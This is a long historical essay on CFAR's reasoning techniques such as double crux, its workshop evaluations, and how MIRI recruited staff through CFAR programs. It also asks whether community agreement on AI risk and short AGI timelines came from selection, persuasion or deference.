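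He said he was not at all sure he was right about how common this was, and that many effective altruists were doing good work for good reasons. One commenter, who had money to give but little time, replied that being told what to do can be a service and was glad that GiveWell had already compared the charities. In a conversation published later as *Totalitarian ethical systems*, Hoffman said he still strongly shared the movement's stated aims but no longer felt comfortable calling himself an effective altruist.

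Harri Besceli, a manager at a fund that supports effective altruism projects, wrote of having learned and gained a lot from the movement, but said that its culture and worldview had interacted with their psychology "in ways that were not good for me." Besceli warned against blaming the movement for one's own neuroses, but also against blaming it too little, and cited an essay by Salamon on burnout as a helpful way to think about the experience. Besceli also said that contact with people outside the movement had made it easier to live by its principles, such as open-minded inquiry.

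The argument over responsibility continued into late 2025. *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* (2025), a LessWrong post, pointed out that a James Bond villain takes heroic responsibility too. In a separate LessWrong discussion, one commenter blamed the idea, or something equivalent, for helping several AI companies justify a race to superintelligence without the public's consent. Another answered that the leaders of those companies mostly wanted power, which is different from taking responsibility. A third noted that Yudkowsky had written a great deal about respecting moral rules even when the stakes are high.

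*Taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process*, a talk to organizers of university groups, tried to recover the idea after the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism. The speaker wanted more ambition and urgency, with firm limits such as nonviolence, and recommended meditation and gratitude instead of guilt. One commenter often adopted the heroic mindset but thought its record was bad. They argued that a hundred people who each solve 1% of a problem will solve all of it, while a hundred who each attempt the whole thing might manage 0.01% apiece and leave 99% undone. The commenter had also seen people cut corners, and talk themselves into bets by imagining a 1% chance of success when the real chance was more like 0.0001%.

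The speaker replied that people do far more harm by taking too little responsibility, and that this harm is harder to see because it consists of things nobody did. But they agreed that heroic responsibility can be "fraught" for people who already organize their careers around doing good, which would describe most of the people likely to apply to MIRI.

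## 2012–2025: CFAR's methods for settling disagreements

CFAR's best-known method for settling disagreements is double crux, in which two people look for a claim that would change both their minds. Duncan Sabien, who then worked for CFAR, published an explanation of it in 2016 and warned that its teachers were still experimenting.

Sabien thought that arguments usually stall because people repeat their conclusions more loudly or decide that the other person is stupid or biased. Often they agree to disagree, which keeps the peace but doesn't answer the question. In double crux, they compare their reasons. If one person believes A and the other doesn't, they look for another claim, B, that they disagree about. B is a double crux if each of them would switch sides on A after switching sides on B. In Sabien's example, two people who disagree about school uniforms might discover that their underlying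 disagreement is about whether uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes.

CFAR's handbook broke the method into five steps. Here is how two invented people, Maya and Tom, might follow them when they disagree about whether AGI will arrive within ten years.

1. They find a disagreement. Maya puts the chance at 70% and Tom puts it at 25%.
2. They make it concrete. They define AGI as an AI that can do any job a person can do from a laptop, and they agree on a date. If Tom had been picturing a robot plumber, some of the disagreement would disappear here.
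3. They look for double cruxes. Each writes a list of what would change their mind, and then they compare lists. Both lists mention whether AI will be able to complete a month-long research project without human help within three years. Maya thinks this is 80% likely, and Tom thinks it is 20% likely.
4. They check that the claim matters as much as they think. Tom imagines that an AI has just finished such a project. If he catches himself reaching for another objection, such as a shortage of electricity, they haven't found his crux yet.
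5. They repeat the process, looking for a crux beneath the crux until they reach something they can research or test.

Suppose both of them would give AGI an 85% chance within the decade if AI passes the three-year test and a 10% chance if it fails. Maya thinks AI has an 80% chance of passing, so her forecast for AGI is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 10%, or 70%. Tom thinks it has a 20% chance, so his is 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 10%, or 25%. Their forecasts differ only because they disagree about how likely AI is to pass the test.

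Neither of them has changed their forecast, but Sabien would still have counted this as a success because they now agree on what the answer depends on. Double crux can therefore work as intended without making a group's opinions more alike, at least until the evidence comes in.

### Aumann's theorem

Sabien asked both people to assume good faith, which included recognizing that each would believe roughly what the other does if exposed to the same things. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann used a stricter version of this assumption in a theorem about two people who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and share a prior, meaning that they assign the same probabilities before seeing any evidence. Aumann proved that if they then see different evidence and their new estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's estimate,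 knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Maya says 70% and Tom says 25%. Then there is a set of possible situations that both know includes the real one, and throughout that set Maya would say 70% and Tom would say 25%. The probability of AGI across the whole set is an average of Maya's estimates within it, so it must be 70%. By the same reasoning, Tom's estimates make it 25%. The probability can't be both, so their estimates can't differ.

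Ideal reasoners might not need to discuss their reasons. If Maya and Tom both started at even odds, her 70% means her evidence favored AGI by 7 to 3, and his 25% means his evidence was 3 to 1 against it. If the two bodies of evidence are independent, each could hear the other's probability, multiply the odds, and get 7 to 9, or about 44%.

Real people meet almost none of the conditions. They don't share a prior, because one may have grown up on science fiction and the other on stories of failed AI predictions. They can't calculate well enough to be Bayesians, and they don't always report their beliefs honestly. They also don't know how well the other person weighed the evidence, so they can't tell how much to learn from that person's probability estimate.

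The theorem is symmetrical. Tom's 25% should move Maya for the same reason that her 70% should move him, so the theorem does not require the junior person to give in to the senior one. But a person who takes the theorem as a standard for ordinary life might see any lasting disagreement as a failure of rationality and feel pressure to end it by agreeing.

### Debugging, Focusing and internal double crux

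CFAR also taught ways to examine one's own mind, including Focusing. When advertising workshops in 2022, CFAR noted that it had adapted this technique from the psychologist Eugene Gendlin. A person attends to a vague physical sense of a problem and tries out words until some seem to fit. Sabien recommended this as a check during double crux. For example, someone might say that uniforms would halve bullying, pause, notice a doubt, and claim only that uniforms would reduce some open bullying. Focusing can bring up an objection that a person had suppressed, but it could also lead someone to mistake a feeling that a teacher suggested for their own.

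Internal double crux applies the double crux method to two conflicting parts of one person. A student torn between working on AI and finishing a PhD might let the two parts argue. The student may learn that the part that wants the PhD has a good reason, such as doubting that AI is dangerous, or may just learn how to quiet it.

In debugging, another person asks the questions, and the outcome depends heavily on what that person treats as a bug. If a researcher can't get motivated to work on AI safety, the helper might look for a fear or a bad habit to fix. But the researcher may be unmotivated because they correctly believe the project is a bad idea, in which case a successful session would remove that belief.

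### Who should change their mind?

If these techniques mainly bring out hidden reasons, people should change their minds in both directions. Maya might discover that she expects AGI soon only because her friends do, and become less confident that it will arrive soon. Teachers should change their minds too when a student has better evidence. Some pairs should end up further apart, because a person who had softened a view out of politeness may find good grounds for it.

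The techniques might instead move the less confident or lower-status person toward the teacher's view. If so, students would change their minds much more than teachers, and mostly in one direction. The students who find it hardest to explain their reasons would move furthest, because an objection that nobody can state is easy to mistake for a weak one. Students might also drift back to their earlier views after going home, where different people have status.

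If students moved toward their teachers' views but not the reverse, that would not prove deference, because teachers sometimes know more. A better test would be to have everyone privately write down a forecast before the lesson, then tell only half of the students what their teachers believe. If only the students who were told moved toward the teachers' forecasts, they would be deferring. Sabien recommended part of this, advising people to write down their own cruxes before hearing their partner's.

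CFAR's published numbers on double crux come from a workshop exercise. Dan Keys, who evaluated CFAR's work, reported on 124 participants who paired off, found a topic they disagreed about, and practiced for about 20 minutes with staff nearby to help. Of these, 49% said they had found a double crux. They rated the value of the conversation at 7.82 out of 10 on average.

That rating averaged 8.08 among participants who found a double crux and 7.56 among those who did not. The gap was twice as large between people who had easily found an interesting disagreement (8.14) and people who had struggled to (7.08). Having a good topic seems to have mattered more than finding a double crux. The handout did not ask whether anyone had changed their mind, and participants practiced mostly with one another, so the ratings provide almost no evidence about deference to teachers.

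In *Contra double crux* (2017), Gregory Lewis argued that the method's benefits come from the virtues it requires, such as treating the other person as a collaborator. He expected double cruxes to be rare, because a reasonable person's view on a hard question rests on many considerations of middling weight, and losing any one of them changes little. Maya and Tom got such a clean result only because I chose numbers that made their whole disagreement depend on one claim. Sabien answered that many people's beliefs do depend heavily on one reason, even if they list twenty. He said he would value the method highly if people could find double cruxes in 40% to 70% of disagreements, and would lean toward dropping it at 10% to 25%. Keys's 49% falls in the higher range, although the participants were beginners judging their own success.

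CFAR staff also ran one informal comparison, in which Eli Tyre and Lauren Lee taught double crux to half of a workshop while Sabien discussed with the other half what makes truth-seeking conversations go well or badly. Sabien thought the double crux group did noticeably better afterward at resolving intellectual disagreements, but he saw a problem with the comparison, since nobody had told his own group to turn their disagreements into concrete predictions. A pair can also resolve a disagreement quickly because one person gives way.

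The technique spread slowly. The LessWrong post *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)* described it as confined to circles directly adjacent to CFAR and learned mostly by word of mouth. Most people therefore learned it from someone already close to the organization.

### The 2015 longitudinal study

Dan Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* examined the longer-term effects of CFAR's workshops. CFAR surveyed 196 people shortly before they attended a workshop between February 2014 and April 2015, and 135 of them completed a follow-up survey an average of 361 days later. The surveys covered well-being, personality, behavior and productivity, mostly through participants' own ratings.

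Keys reported each change as an effect size, d, which is the change relative to the spread of the original answers. A d of 0.3 would move someone from the 50th percentile of the group to about the 62nd.

| Measure | Change (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Using effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Finding emotions helpful rather than a hindrance | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work, school or career | 0.36 | Yes |
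| Finding new techniques that work | 0.34 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Solving a logic puzzle | 0.19 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Having useful conversations about self-improvement | 0.02 | No |

People reported feeling and working better, but the study found no clear sign that they reasoned better. The share who solved the puzzle rose from 34% to 43%, which could easily have been chance. Keys also tried to measure three other errors of judgment, including overconfidence, but the sample was too small for them to show up even before the workshop.

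The study had no control group. Keys decided against randomizing it because that would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and turning them away for a year. CFAR had run a small randomized trial in 2012, in which people reported more emotional stability and more confidence in their ability to solve problems, but Keys cautioned that it measured many outcomes in few people. In the larger study, some participants may have improved for other reasons, or come at a low point and then recovered. Keys checked several such explanations and thought them unlikely to account for most of the change. If everyone who skipped the second survey had stayed the same, the true effects would be 69% as large as those measured.

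Keys suspected that workshops taught people which answers were desirable. Participants heard that they should plan for obstacles, and this was the project habit that rose the most (d = 0.48). Some of them may have learned to say that they planned for obstacles without doing it more. The same effect could distort answers to a question about AI risk, but CFAR didn't ask one. Keys wrote that the study did not focus on the accuracy of participants' beliefs.

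### Salamon's second thoughts

In January 2020 Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, published *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*. She wrote that even good scientists often responded to questions about AI with stray intuitions, such as the idea that AIs wouldn't hurt us because they are our offspring, and then went back to thinking about lunch. CFAR had built exercises to help them think further. Double crux, for example, could turn an unexplained feeling that AI is safe or dangerous into reasons that two people could compare.

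Salamon worried that some of CFAR's practice had also taught people not to notice things. She compared this to her early work as a math tutor, when she realized she had been unconsciously cueing students to act as though her explanations made sense. The students nodded, so she lost the evidence that they were confused. A double crux instructor could make the same mistake, and would then sincerely report that the student had been persuaded.

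She had talked with "small hundreds" of people who were starting to take the prospect of transformative AI seriously, and guessed that the process was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. Some no longer knew whether they were allowed to buy hot cocoa or enjoy a day at the beach, or when to trust their own judgment. In her paraphrase, people who doubted their judgment reasoned that because AI risk was so important, they should "pick some random person at MIRI" or a similar organization and assume that person knew more about their career than they did.

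Salamon thought CFAR had sometimes disabled people's "epistemic immune system," the habits that protect them from nonsense and rash decisions. For example, a newcomer might dismiss an idea because it seems creepy, or refuse to estimate something without proper evidence. These habits can keep a person from joining a cult, but also from recognizing a real danger from AI. CFAR taught people to question their immediate distaste, and the Sequences encouraged them to form beliefs without conventional evidence. People who learned these lessons could also lose some of their ability to detect false claims.

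She guessed that the masking was "strategically significant" but not overwhelming. She also thought that many people had benefited, and that some had felt able to think about AI only because of what they learned at CFAR. Her account fits neither reading neatly. Weakening people's defenses makes them easier to persuade, but what they come to believe depends on what they hear next, and at CFAR they were likely to hear about AI risk.

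### The self-review and the new workshops

At the end of 2025, Salamon went further in a fundraising post for CFAR, writing that she had been scared about AI risk all the time at the old workshops. She had paid the most attention to guests who might do good safety work, and had looked partly for people who thought in "MIRI-ish ways." She said other staff had also judged people too narrowly, which had made the alumni community narrower. She thought instructors had tried to do something "to" their guests and had claimed more authority about what to believe than they deserved. She also regretted some uses of the techniques on colleagues, a subject former members had raised in 2021.

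Salamon's admission is good evidence that the teachers had a preferred direction, because it went against her own interest and, by her own account, she was often in charge. It is weaker evidence that guests moved in that direction, because she was describing whom she noticed and invited back. That selection alone could make the alumni more alike without changing anyone's mind.

CFAR ran four workshops in the Czech Republic in 2022. Its next full workshop was in November 2025, according to CFAR's *November 2025 workshop pilot program*. The length and setting stayed the same, but several other things changed.

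- All instructors now work very part-time, so fewer of them depend on CFAR for their income or sense of purpose.
- About a third of the material is new, much of it on respecting what makes each person who they are.
- CFAR no longer designs workshops to recruit people for AI safety, or tells guests that attending will help with AI risk.
- Instructors are supposed to present themselves as fellow hobbyists and to encourage guests to trust their own judgment.

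In Questing, the longest new exercise, a guest works on whatever they like for about ten minutes while a partner helps at their direction, and then they swap. Guests rated it above every other activity in November. Salamon reported that similar exercises had once left many people feeling rushed or attacked. She said the problem of power over guests "looks solved," based on exit surveys and how relaxed the instructors felt, but similar signals had misled her as a tutor. CFAR put double crux on the program of a shorter trial workshop in June 2025 but did not list it among the classic techniques it expected to teach in November.

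Sabien wasn't reassured, and when CFAR announced the new workshops in September 2025, he wrote that he would strongly discourage friends and family from going. He said that people become vulnerable when they spend days reconsidering their minds in an isolated house, especially when the instructors have higher status. He had come to believe that certain staff had agendas, often undisclosed, that they sometimes put ahead of a guest's interests, though he thought more than 95% of guests had been fine. He gave few details and said he was not free to share more.

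Salamon disagreed, writing that she had always felt a duty of care toward participants and had generally told them when she was talking to them with AI safety recruiting in mind. Another former workshop instructor said this broadly matched their experience. Salamon thought the mistakes were in how groups form beliefs, not in how staff treated individuals. One commenter thought the group problem was serious in itself, and said that CFAR had often helped people, including them, but had also fairly often damaged people's thinking because it didn't let newcomers help shape the group's account of itself. Salamon agreed that such problems are hard to fix quickly. She said this was more or less why restarting CFAR had taken her five years, and that she might still close it if the problems proved too hard.

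## 2014–2020: recruitment through workshops

At the earlier workshops, Salamon had looked partly for guests who thought in "MIRI-ish ways," and some guests later worked at MIRI. By the late 2010s, the path from reader to employee had several stages. At each stage, MIRI's staff learned more about the candidate and the candidate heard more of MIRI's arguments. A recruit who agreed with MIRI might therefore have been chosen for agreeing or persuaded along the way.

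### From reader to employee

A recruit might start with the Sequences or with Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. Some readers then joined a MIRIx group, which met independently to discuss MIRI's research while MIRI paid for the snacks. Others went to an ordinary CFAR workshop, where, according to Sabien, the staff looked for people who might want to get involved with MIRI.

In July 2015 CFAR ran a free three-week summer program for MIRI on superintelligence alignment research, one of two programs that dealt directly with AI. The organizers had planned to hold it only if they found at least 14 good participants. One commenter on the announcement guessed that most of the people interested had already cared about AI risk before it became mainstream. Another disagreed, saying that mathematicians who would once have been harder to interest had applied. By 2019 the program was in its fifth year and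 lasted two weeks. That year's announcement, *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open*, promised CFAR's techniques, several days of research with MIRI staff, and a grounding in "the MIRI perspective on AI safety."

The second program, AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), was a five-day workshop that MIRI and CFAR ran together starting in February 2018. In a comment on *AIRCS Workshop*, a 2020 post by a rejected applicant named Arthur, a staff member said the workshop had about 15 participants and ran about nine times a year. The 2019 post *MIRI Summer Fellows Program* gave its frequency as about once every two months.

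| Stage | Who it was for | What they did | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAR workshop | People interested in reasoning | Learned techniques such as double crux | CFAR staff, informally |
| Summer Fellows Program | Mathematicians, computer scientists and programmers interested in alignment | Studied CFAR's techniques and MIRI's views, and tried research | MIRI staff, who interviewed finalists for at least one year's program |
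| AIRCS | Mostly computer scientists and mathematicians, from experts on AI safety to newcomers | Learned CFAR's techniques and discussed AI risk | MIRI's recruiter and his colleagues, if the guest was applying for a job |
| Trial | Applicants for technical jobs | Did a paid programming task | MIRI's recruiter |

At 15 people a workshop, AIRCS had room for roughly 90 to 135 guests a year. MIRI had only 26 staff in 2026, so nearly all the guests must have gone elsewhere. Salamon considered this a good result. She wrote that some people went straight from AIRCS to MIRI, while others came back several times, did safety research at another organization, or realized the field was not for them. Neither she nor the other organizers who answered Arthur said how many took each path.

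### CFAR's turn to AI safety

CFAR had presented itself as "cause-neutral," meaning that it taught reasoning to people regardless of which problem they cared about. Salamon announced in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* (December 3, 2016) that CFAR would now concentrate on AI. She thought poor collective reasoning was holding back AI safety more than a shortage of supporters was. CFAR would therefore try to improve the thinking of machine learning researchers, effective altruists choosing careers, and people who study rationality itself.

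She promised that CFAR would teach general thinking skills instead of spreading its own opinions about AI, because nobody yet had opinions good enough to copy. She called this "Brier boosting," after the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened. If an event occurs, a 70% forecast scores 0.09 and a 90% forecast scores 0.01. A commenter pointed out that lower scores are better, so boosting a Brier score would mean making forecasts worse.

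Some readers doubted that an organization with an official view on AI could keep this promise. In the comments on *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, a guest at that year's May workshop said they had been willing to attend partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, or at least pretended to be. The guest was very skeptical of MIRI's work on AI and suspected others were too. Another commenter, who thought AI safety was important, expected guests to face more pressure to accept the community's consensus without thinking it through.

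On December 12, Salamon published a reply, *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*. She said CFAR would give students any information they wanted, even if the staff found it misleading, and would introduce them to skilled thinkers whatever those people believed. She said it would also avoid any method that would be less effective if students understood it. She later admitted that instructors had tried to do something "to" their guests, which suggests that CFAR didn't always manage this. She also said she had let down Valentine Smith and Julia Galef, who joined in 2012 to build a cause-neutral organization.

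A lawyer who had attended one of the first training camps in 2011 said he would probably stop donating. He thought CFAR's teachers would be tempted to discover and promote only the kinds of reasoning that made AI risk look important, and that they would struggle to notice if they failed. Someone working on global warming can check the temperature, but there is no similar measurement for the danger from AI.

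One reader answered that a group can coordinate better if members know that the others are all dedicated to AI safety, because they can then make plans that depend on each other. This is a real benefit, but a member who stops believing in the project would disrupt the plans of everyone counting on them, and might put off saying so. Another reader thought it would be better if CFAR attracted fewer people but selected them more strictly for their relevance to AI safety.

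Salamon wasn't happy with either description of CFAR. When Zolayvar (2016) posted the change as a claim for discussion in *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, Salamon asked for a "wrong question button." She tried the description "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk," but admitted that she hadn't worked out how to say this clearly.

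### What the funder wanted

Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* explains why the foundation granted CFAR $1,035,000 over two years, a decision it made before the summer of 2016. Open Philanthropy thought CFAR's management fell below the foundation's usual standard, but it made the grant mainly because CFAR had already attracted talented people to causes the foundation cared about, AI risk in particular, and it wanted more of this "pipeline-building." Open Philanthropy was therefore funding CFAR partly to find people for AI safety months before Salamon announced the new focus.

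The foundation understood that the 2015 summer program had been fairly successful at recruiting researchers for MIRI, though it gave no number. It first guessed that this might be quite valuable, then substantially lowered its estimate after evaluating MIRI's work, though it said it was still quite unsure. It also worried that CFAR might mainly attract people with no background in AI.

When Open Philanthropy gave CFAR another $1,000,000 in January 2018, it said it would judge the grant mainly by whether CFAR could show that its programs had improved people's careers. In 2016 it had planned to ask how many alumni had changed their plans and whether MIRI had made new hires. These were reasonable criteria for a funder, but they did not measure the accuracy that Salamon had promised to improve. A participant who thought hard about AI and concluded that the danger was small would count as a success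 only if they then did something else the foundation valued.

### How much of CFAR was a funnel?

One commenter estimated that CFAR was about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI, but did not say what the percentage measured. Sabien thought the figure was right only for 2018 to 2020, based on CFAR's total effort and what it taught. He said that even before 2018, CFAR ran some programs to steer promising people toward MIRI. AIRCS began as a nearly independent project and grew into one of CFAR's two or three most important activities.

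Salamon said that MIRI had paid the direct costs of AIRCS and lent researchers to help run it because it needed to hire for particular research programs. She said AIRCS had not resumed by October 2021 mainly because MIRI had since ended those programs, and less because of the pandemic. The person who had asked about the 60% thought it was misleading to say that CFAR was no longer a source of hires when it had run hardly any public programs for two years.

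CFAR could have put little of its effort into recruiting and still have supplied much of MIRI's staff. Suppose 500 people attended CFAR's programs and ten of them joined MIRI, which hired 15 people in all. Only 2% of attendees would have gone to MIRI, and a typical attendee would reasonably deny that CFAR was a recruiting program, but two-thirds of MIRI's new staff would have come through it. The share of MIRI's hires who came through CFAR matters more for understanding agreement at MIRI, and nobody in the exchange gave it.

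### Arthur at AIRCS

Arthur was a French researcher in logic and automata theory who had read Yudkowsky's novel and then the Sequences. In February 2019, Yudkowsky shared a post by Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher and recruiter, urging software engineers in effective altruism to apply to MIRI. Arthur then applied, took a multiple-choice test and had two hour-long calls. In the first call, he told the interviewer that he wasn't convinced MIRI's work was important, and that MIRI had an incentive to be persuasive because it depended on donations. MIRI still paid him for a two-day programming task and flew him to California.

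At AIRCS, Arthur learned double crux and Focusing, and took part in Circling, a group conversation exercise. He was supposed to talk about his feelings and personal problems. He found this "extremely awkward" because his main problem was that he needed a job, and some of the people listening might help decide whether he got one. Shlegeris agreed and said he wished he knew how to do it better, though he thought Arthur had described Circling badly.

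In a talk on when human-level AI might arrive, Shlegeris compared the computing power of the world's computers with that of brains and of evolution. By this comparison, a supercomputer should already have been able to simulate a human. He then asked the audience what was wrong with the argument. Arthur thought the whole approach was mistaken, because programs don't work until someone has a precise plan and makes them work. He gave a narrower objection, mostly because he found his full objection hard to put into words, but also because raising it "probably would not have helped my recruitment."

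Arthur was willing to support a hundred researchers' careers if there was even a 2% chance that AI would destroy all life within a century, and he kept asking the staff why they thought the chance was that high. One said that AGI was fewer than ten breakthroughs away. Others pointed to how fast the field was moving. After an introduction to double crux, he realized that he was much more pessimistic than they were about whether science would keep producing fundamental discoveries. The technique is roughly meant to find such underlying disagreements, but finding this one did not change his mind. A MIRI staff member told him that his questions showed he didn't really understand the risks.

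Half a week later, Shlegeris told Arthur that MIRI didn't want to move forward with him for now. Arthur guessed that his skepticism and how little he had contributed to discussions had counted against him. Shlegeris replied that Arthur was very smart but didn't have enough background in AI safety, and that he had suspected this beforehand but invited Arthur as a gamble. Shlegeris and Salamon also said that Arthur had misunderstood several things people told him, including a supposed rule against discussing AI safety with anyone who hadn't asked. Arthur accepted that he had probably misremembered some of what he heard, and said he had been glad to attend.

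MIRI knew about Arthur's doubts from the first call and spent money on him anyway, which is good evidence that it did not strictly require applicants to share its beliefs. But requiring a background in AI safety can have a similar effect to requiring belief. People who think the danger is remote have little reason to spend years reading about it, so the applicants who know the field best will mostly be people who already worry about it.

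### Viktoriya's application

In *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next* (2022), Viktoriya described losing a job she badly wanted. She was living in Russia, opposed its war in Ukraine, and needed an employer who could get her a visa. In February 2020, she applied to MIRI as a software engineer. Shlegeris rejected her in March but sent a list of tasks that might change his mind, each of which looked like about a week's work. She had to choose between doing one and applying to other American companies before a visa deadline. She chose the task because she didn't want to spend time on companies that weren't working on alignment.

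In an earlier post, *Is MIRI actually hiring and does Buck Shlegeris still work*, she said she had solved eight chapters of exercises in Lean, a program for checking proofs, and that Shlegeris told her he was impressed. Two months later he said that the pandemic had stopped hiring and that MIRI would contact her when it resumed. MIRI never contacted her, though she wrote that it hired at least three other people in the meantime. She suspected that it had stopped needing programmers and was blaming the pandemic. Salamon offered to talk to her about jobs but didn't answer her messages.

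A former MIRI employee who had handled some of these inquiries replied that MIRI did track applicants, but that nobody seemed to check whether any were being overlooked. Borderline candidates could wait a long time or never hear back. Viktoriya had also learned that Shlegeris, who made the promise, left MIRI in 2020 and so was no longer there to keep it. She still found it hard to believe that MIRI had forgotten, because she had reminded it publicly in 2021.

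Whichever explanation is right, the process did not select efficiently for belief in her case, because MIRI lost someone who already cared about alignment and had given up a week to show it.

### Two people who did join

Shlegeris himself agreed to work on MIRI's research plan before he had a strong independent impression of why it made sense. He had been the first engineer at Triplebyte, the company whose test MIRI gave to applicants. He tried to judge MIRI's research by reading about it online, and later said he did "a pretty bad job." He then spent a trial month at OpenAI with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who didn't offer him a job. He took MIRI's offer mostly because Soares had impressed him on computer science and physics, Yudkowsky's writing seemed very smart, and his skills suited the institute.

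Edward Kmett, well known among Haskell programmers, joined on different terms. He had worked with MIRI for about 16 months when he answered Arthur's post. He wrote that his goals only partly matched MIRI's, so he helped where the two overlapped. Some of his projects needed outside feedback and wouldn't have worked in private. Soares let him choose what to work on, and Kmett joked that Soares couldn't have found a better way to "leash me to his cause." Kmett later left to run software at the chip company Groq.

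These two cases show that MIRI didn't require every recruit to arrive with the same beliefs, but both were unusual. Kmett's reputation gave him bargaining power that most applicants lacked, and MIRI had offered Shlegeris an internship before his month at OpenAI.

### What the route selected for

A long recruitment process can select mostly believers even if nobody rejects the doubters. Suppose there are a thousand readers, half of whom believe AI will probably be catastrophic, and four steps between reading and a job. At each step, half of the believers continue but only a quarter of the doubters do, because doubters are less willing to give up a week of holiday. About 31 believers and two doubters would be hired, so 94% of the new staff would believe AI will probably be catastrophic, even if the interviewers never asked about AI risk.

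The route also favored people who could tolerate secrecy. Arthur said he still didn't know what he would do at MIRI if hired, and many recruits in these years joined projects that MIRI did not describe publicly. Applicants who insisted on judging the research before accepting a job would probably have given up, and they might also have been more likely to question it later.

Enjoying each other's company also mattered. AIRCS guests spent several days eating, talking and cleaning up together. One commenter on *AIRCS Workshop* defended this as a way to find interesting people, and thought it healthier than hiring only people who agree. Kmett said this account was close to how things worked. But shared assumptions make conversation easier, so staff who chose people they enjoyed talking to would sometimes have unintentionally chosen people who agreed with them.

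### The survey nobody published

To separate selection from persuasion, MIRI and CFAR would have needed to record people's beliefs before their first workshop. They could have asked each guest for a P(doom), meaning their probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable loss, and for a forecast of when AGI will arrive. They could then have repeated the questions after the workshop and a year after MIRI's hiring decisions, including with the people it turned down. If the guests who later joined MIRI had started with an average P(doom) of 60% and the others with 20%, selection would explain most of the difference. If both groups had started at 20% and only the recruits had risen to 60%, the difference would have come from something that happened after the first survey. The results would show the size of that change, but not whether it came from the arguments or from the people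 around them.

CFAR knew how to track workshop guests' views on AI risk, because its longitudinal study had followed guests in much the same way, but that study did not ask about AI risk. Open Philanthropy asked about careers and hires. MIRI's only published internal poll dates from 2023, years after most of these workshops, so there are no earlier answers to compare it with.

The timing of the questions would have mattered too. At the end of AIRCS, Arthur filled in a feedback form while he was waiting to hear about the job. If the form had asked how likely AI was to kill everyone, an applicant in his position would have had a reason to overstate his estimate.

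## 2017–2020: secret research and shorter forecasts

MIRI wanted the engineers it met at AIRCS for a research program it had started in 2017 and was keeping mostly secret. The program began soon after MIRI's leaders shortened their timelines, as the community calls forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

### Shorter timelines

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, held a conference on AI at Asilomar in California. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that Soares had sat on a safety panel with people from DeepMind, OpenAI and universities. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor remembered hearing someone at the conference describe a "short timelines bug" that was spreading among the guests. By this account, a well-known researcher had been persuading people that human-level AI was 5 to 15 years away. Taylor wrote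 that the leaders of MIRI and CFAR shortened their timelines too. One person noticed that his forecast only ever got shorter and decided to make the whole change at once.

That can be good reasoning. Someone whose forecast has dropped from 40 years to 30 and then to 25 has probably been reacting too slowly to the evidence, and should jump ahead to where the trend is going. But if his forecast keeps dropping because his friends' forecasts are dropping, jumping ahead just makes him agree with them sooner.

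MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (April 2017) attributed the change to public evidence. AI was attracting more money and talent, and leading companies had made AGI their stated goal. DeepMind's AlphaGo had also beaten top Go players without any new conceptual breakthrough, which suggested that AGI might need fewer breakthroughs than MIRI had thought. On average, MIRI's researchers now gave AGI a "moderately higher probability" of arriving before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. They had not reached a consensus, and their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not exist by then.

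This is much milder than 5 to 15 years. Both accounts could be accurate, because MIRI was averaging across its research staff and Taylor was describing its leaders. Yudkowsky, at least, was already considering short timelines before the conference. He wrote in March 2016 that he seemed to be planning for somewhere between 8 and 40 years.

In October 2017 Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that nobody could forecast AGI's arrival with much confidence. He opened with an experiment in which smoke filled a room while students answered a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but five out of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. People in a group can stay calm because everyone else looks calm. Fear can spread the same way, and some members of the community suspected that this was happening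 to them.

Raymond Arnold was unusually frank about deferring to others on timelines in *“Taking AI Risk Seriously” (thoughts by Critch)* (2018), which drew on conversations with Andrew Critch, one of CFAR's founders. In 2016 Arnold had guessed that AGI was 25 to 100 years away. Two years later he thought ten years was plausible and thirty quite likely. He cited real progress in AI, but admitted that a "somewhat embarrassing chunk" of his new estimate came from what smart people he respected seemed to think. He added that those people might themselves be in a "runaway information cascade," in which everyone adopts a belief because others already have. He had also learned to give Critch the benefit of the doubt, because Critch's ridiculous-sounding claims usually made sense after an hour or two of argument. His trust in Critch therefore rested partly on arguments he had checked, but those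 arguments were not about timelines.

In December 2019 Riceissa, a LessWrong user, asked whether the leaders of MIRI and CFAR, and Salamon in particular, had very short timelines and thought doom was highly probable. One commenter compared the community to a herd running from a jaguar that most of its members hadn't seen. Running is often sensible in that situation, but the commenter worried that the leaders of the herd were "very secretive" about why they thought a jaguar was coming. The commenter said that well-informed people at several organizations, including MIRI, explicitly advised against sharing information about timelines.

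Participants in the thread also discussed an anonymous post claiming that Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had misled MIRI's leaders about timelines. One participant called the idea that MIRI deferred to Amodei "not even remotely reasonable," and another, who had lived with him, said his motives were nothing like those the post attributed to him. Others pointed to what Yudkowsky and MIRI had published on the subject. Riceissa, who had already read it, replied that it didn't sound like what they had heard in private.

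The shift also reached beyond Berkeley. Staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had been at Asilomar too, and FHI (2017) reported that Nick Bostrom had begun a project on what the AI safety community could do if AGI was close. AI's rapid progress since then makes shortening timelines in 2017 look like good judgment. But people can also come to a correct belief by deferring to others, so we can't infer from that progress how many had worked it out for themselves.

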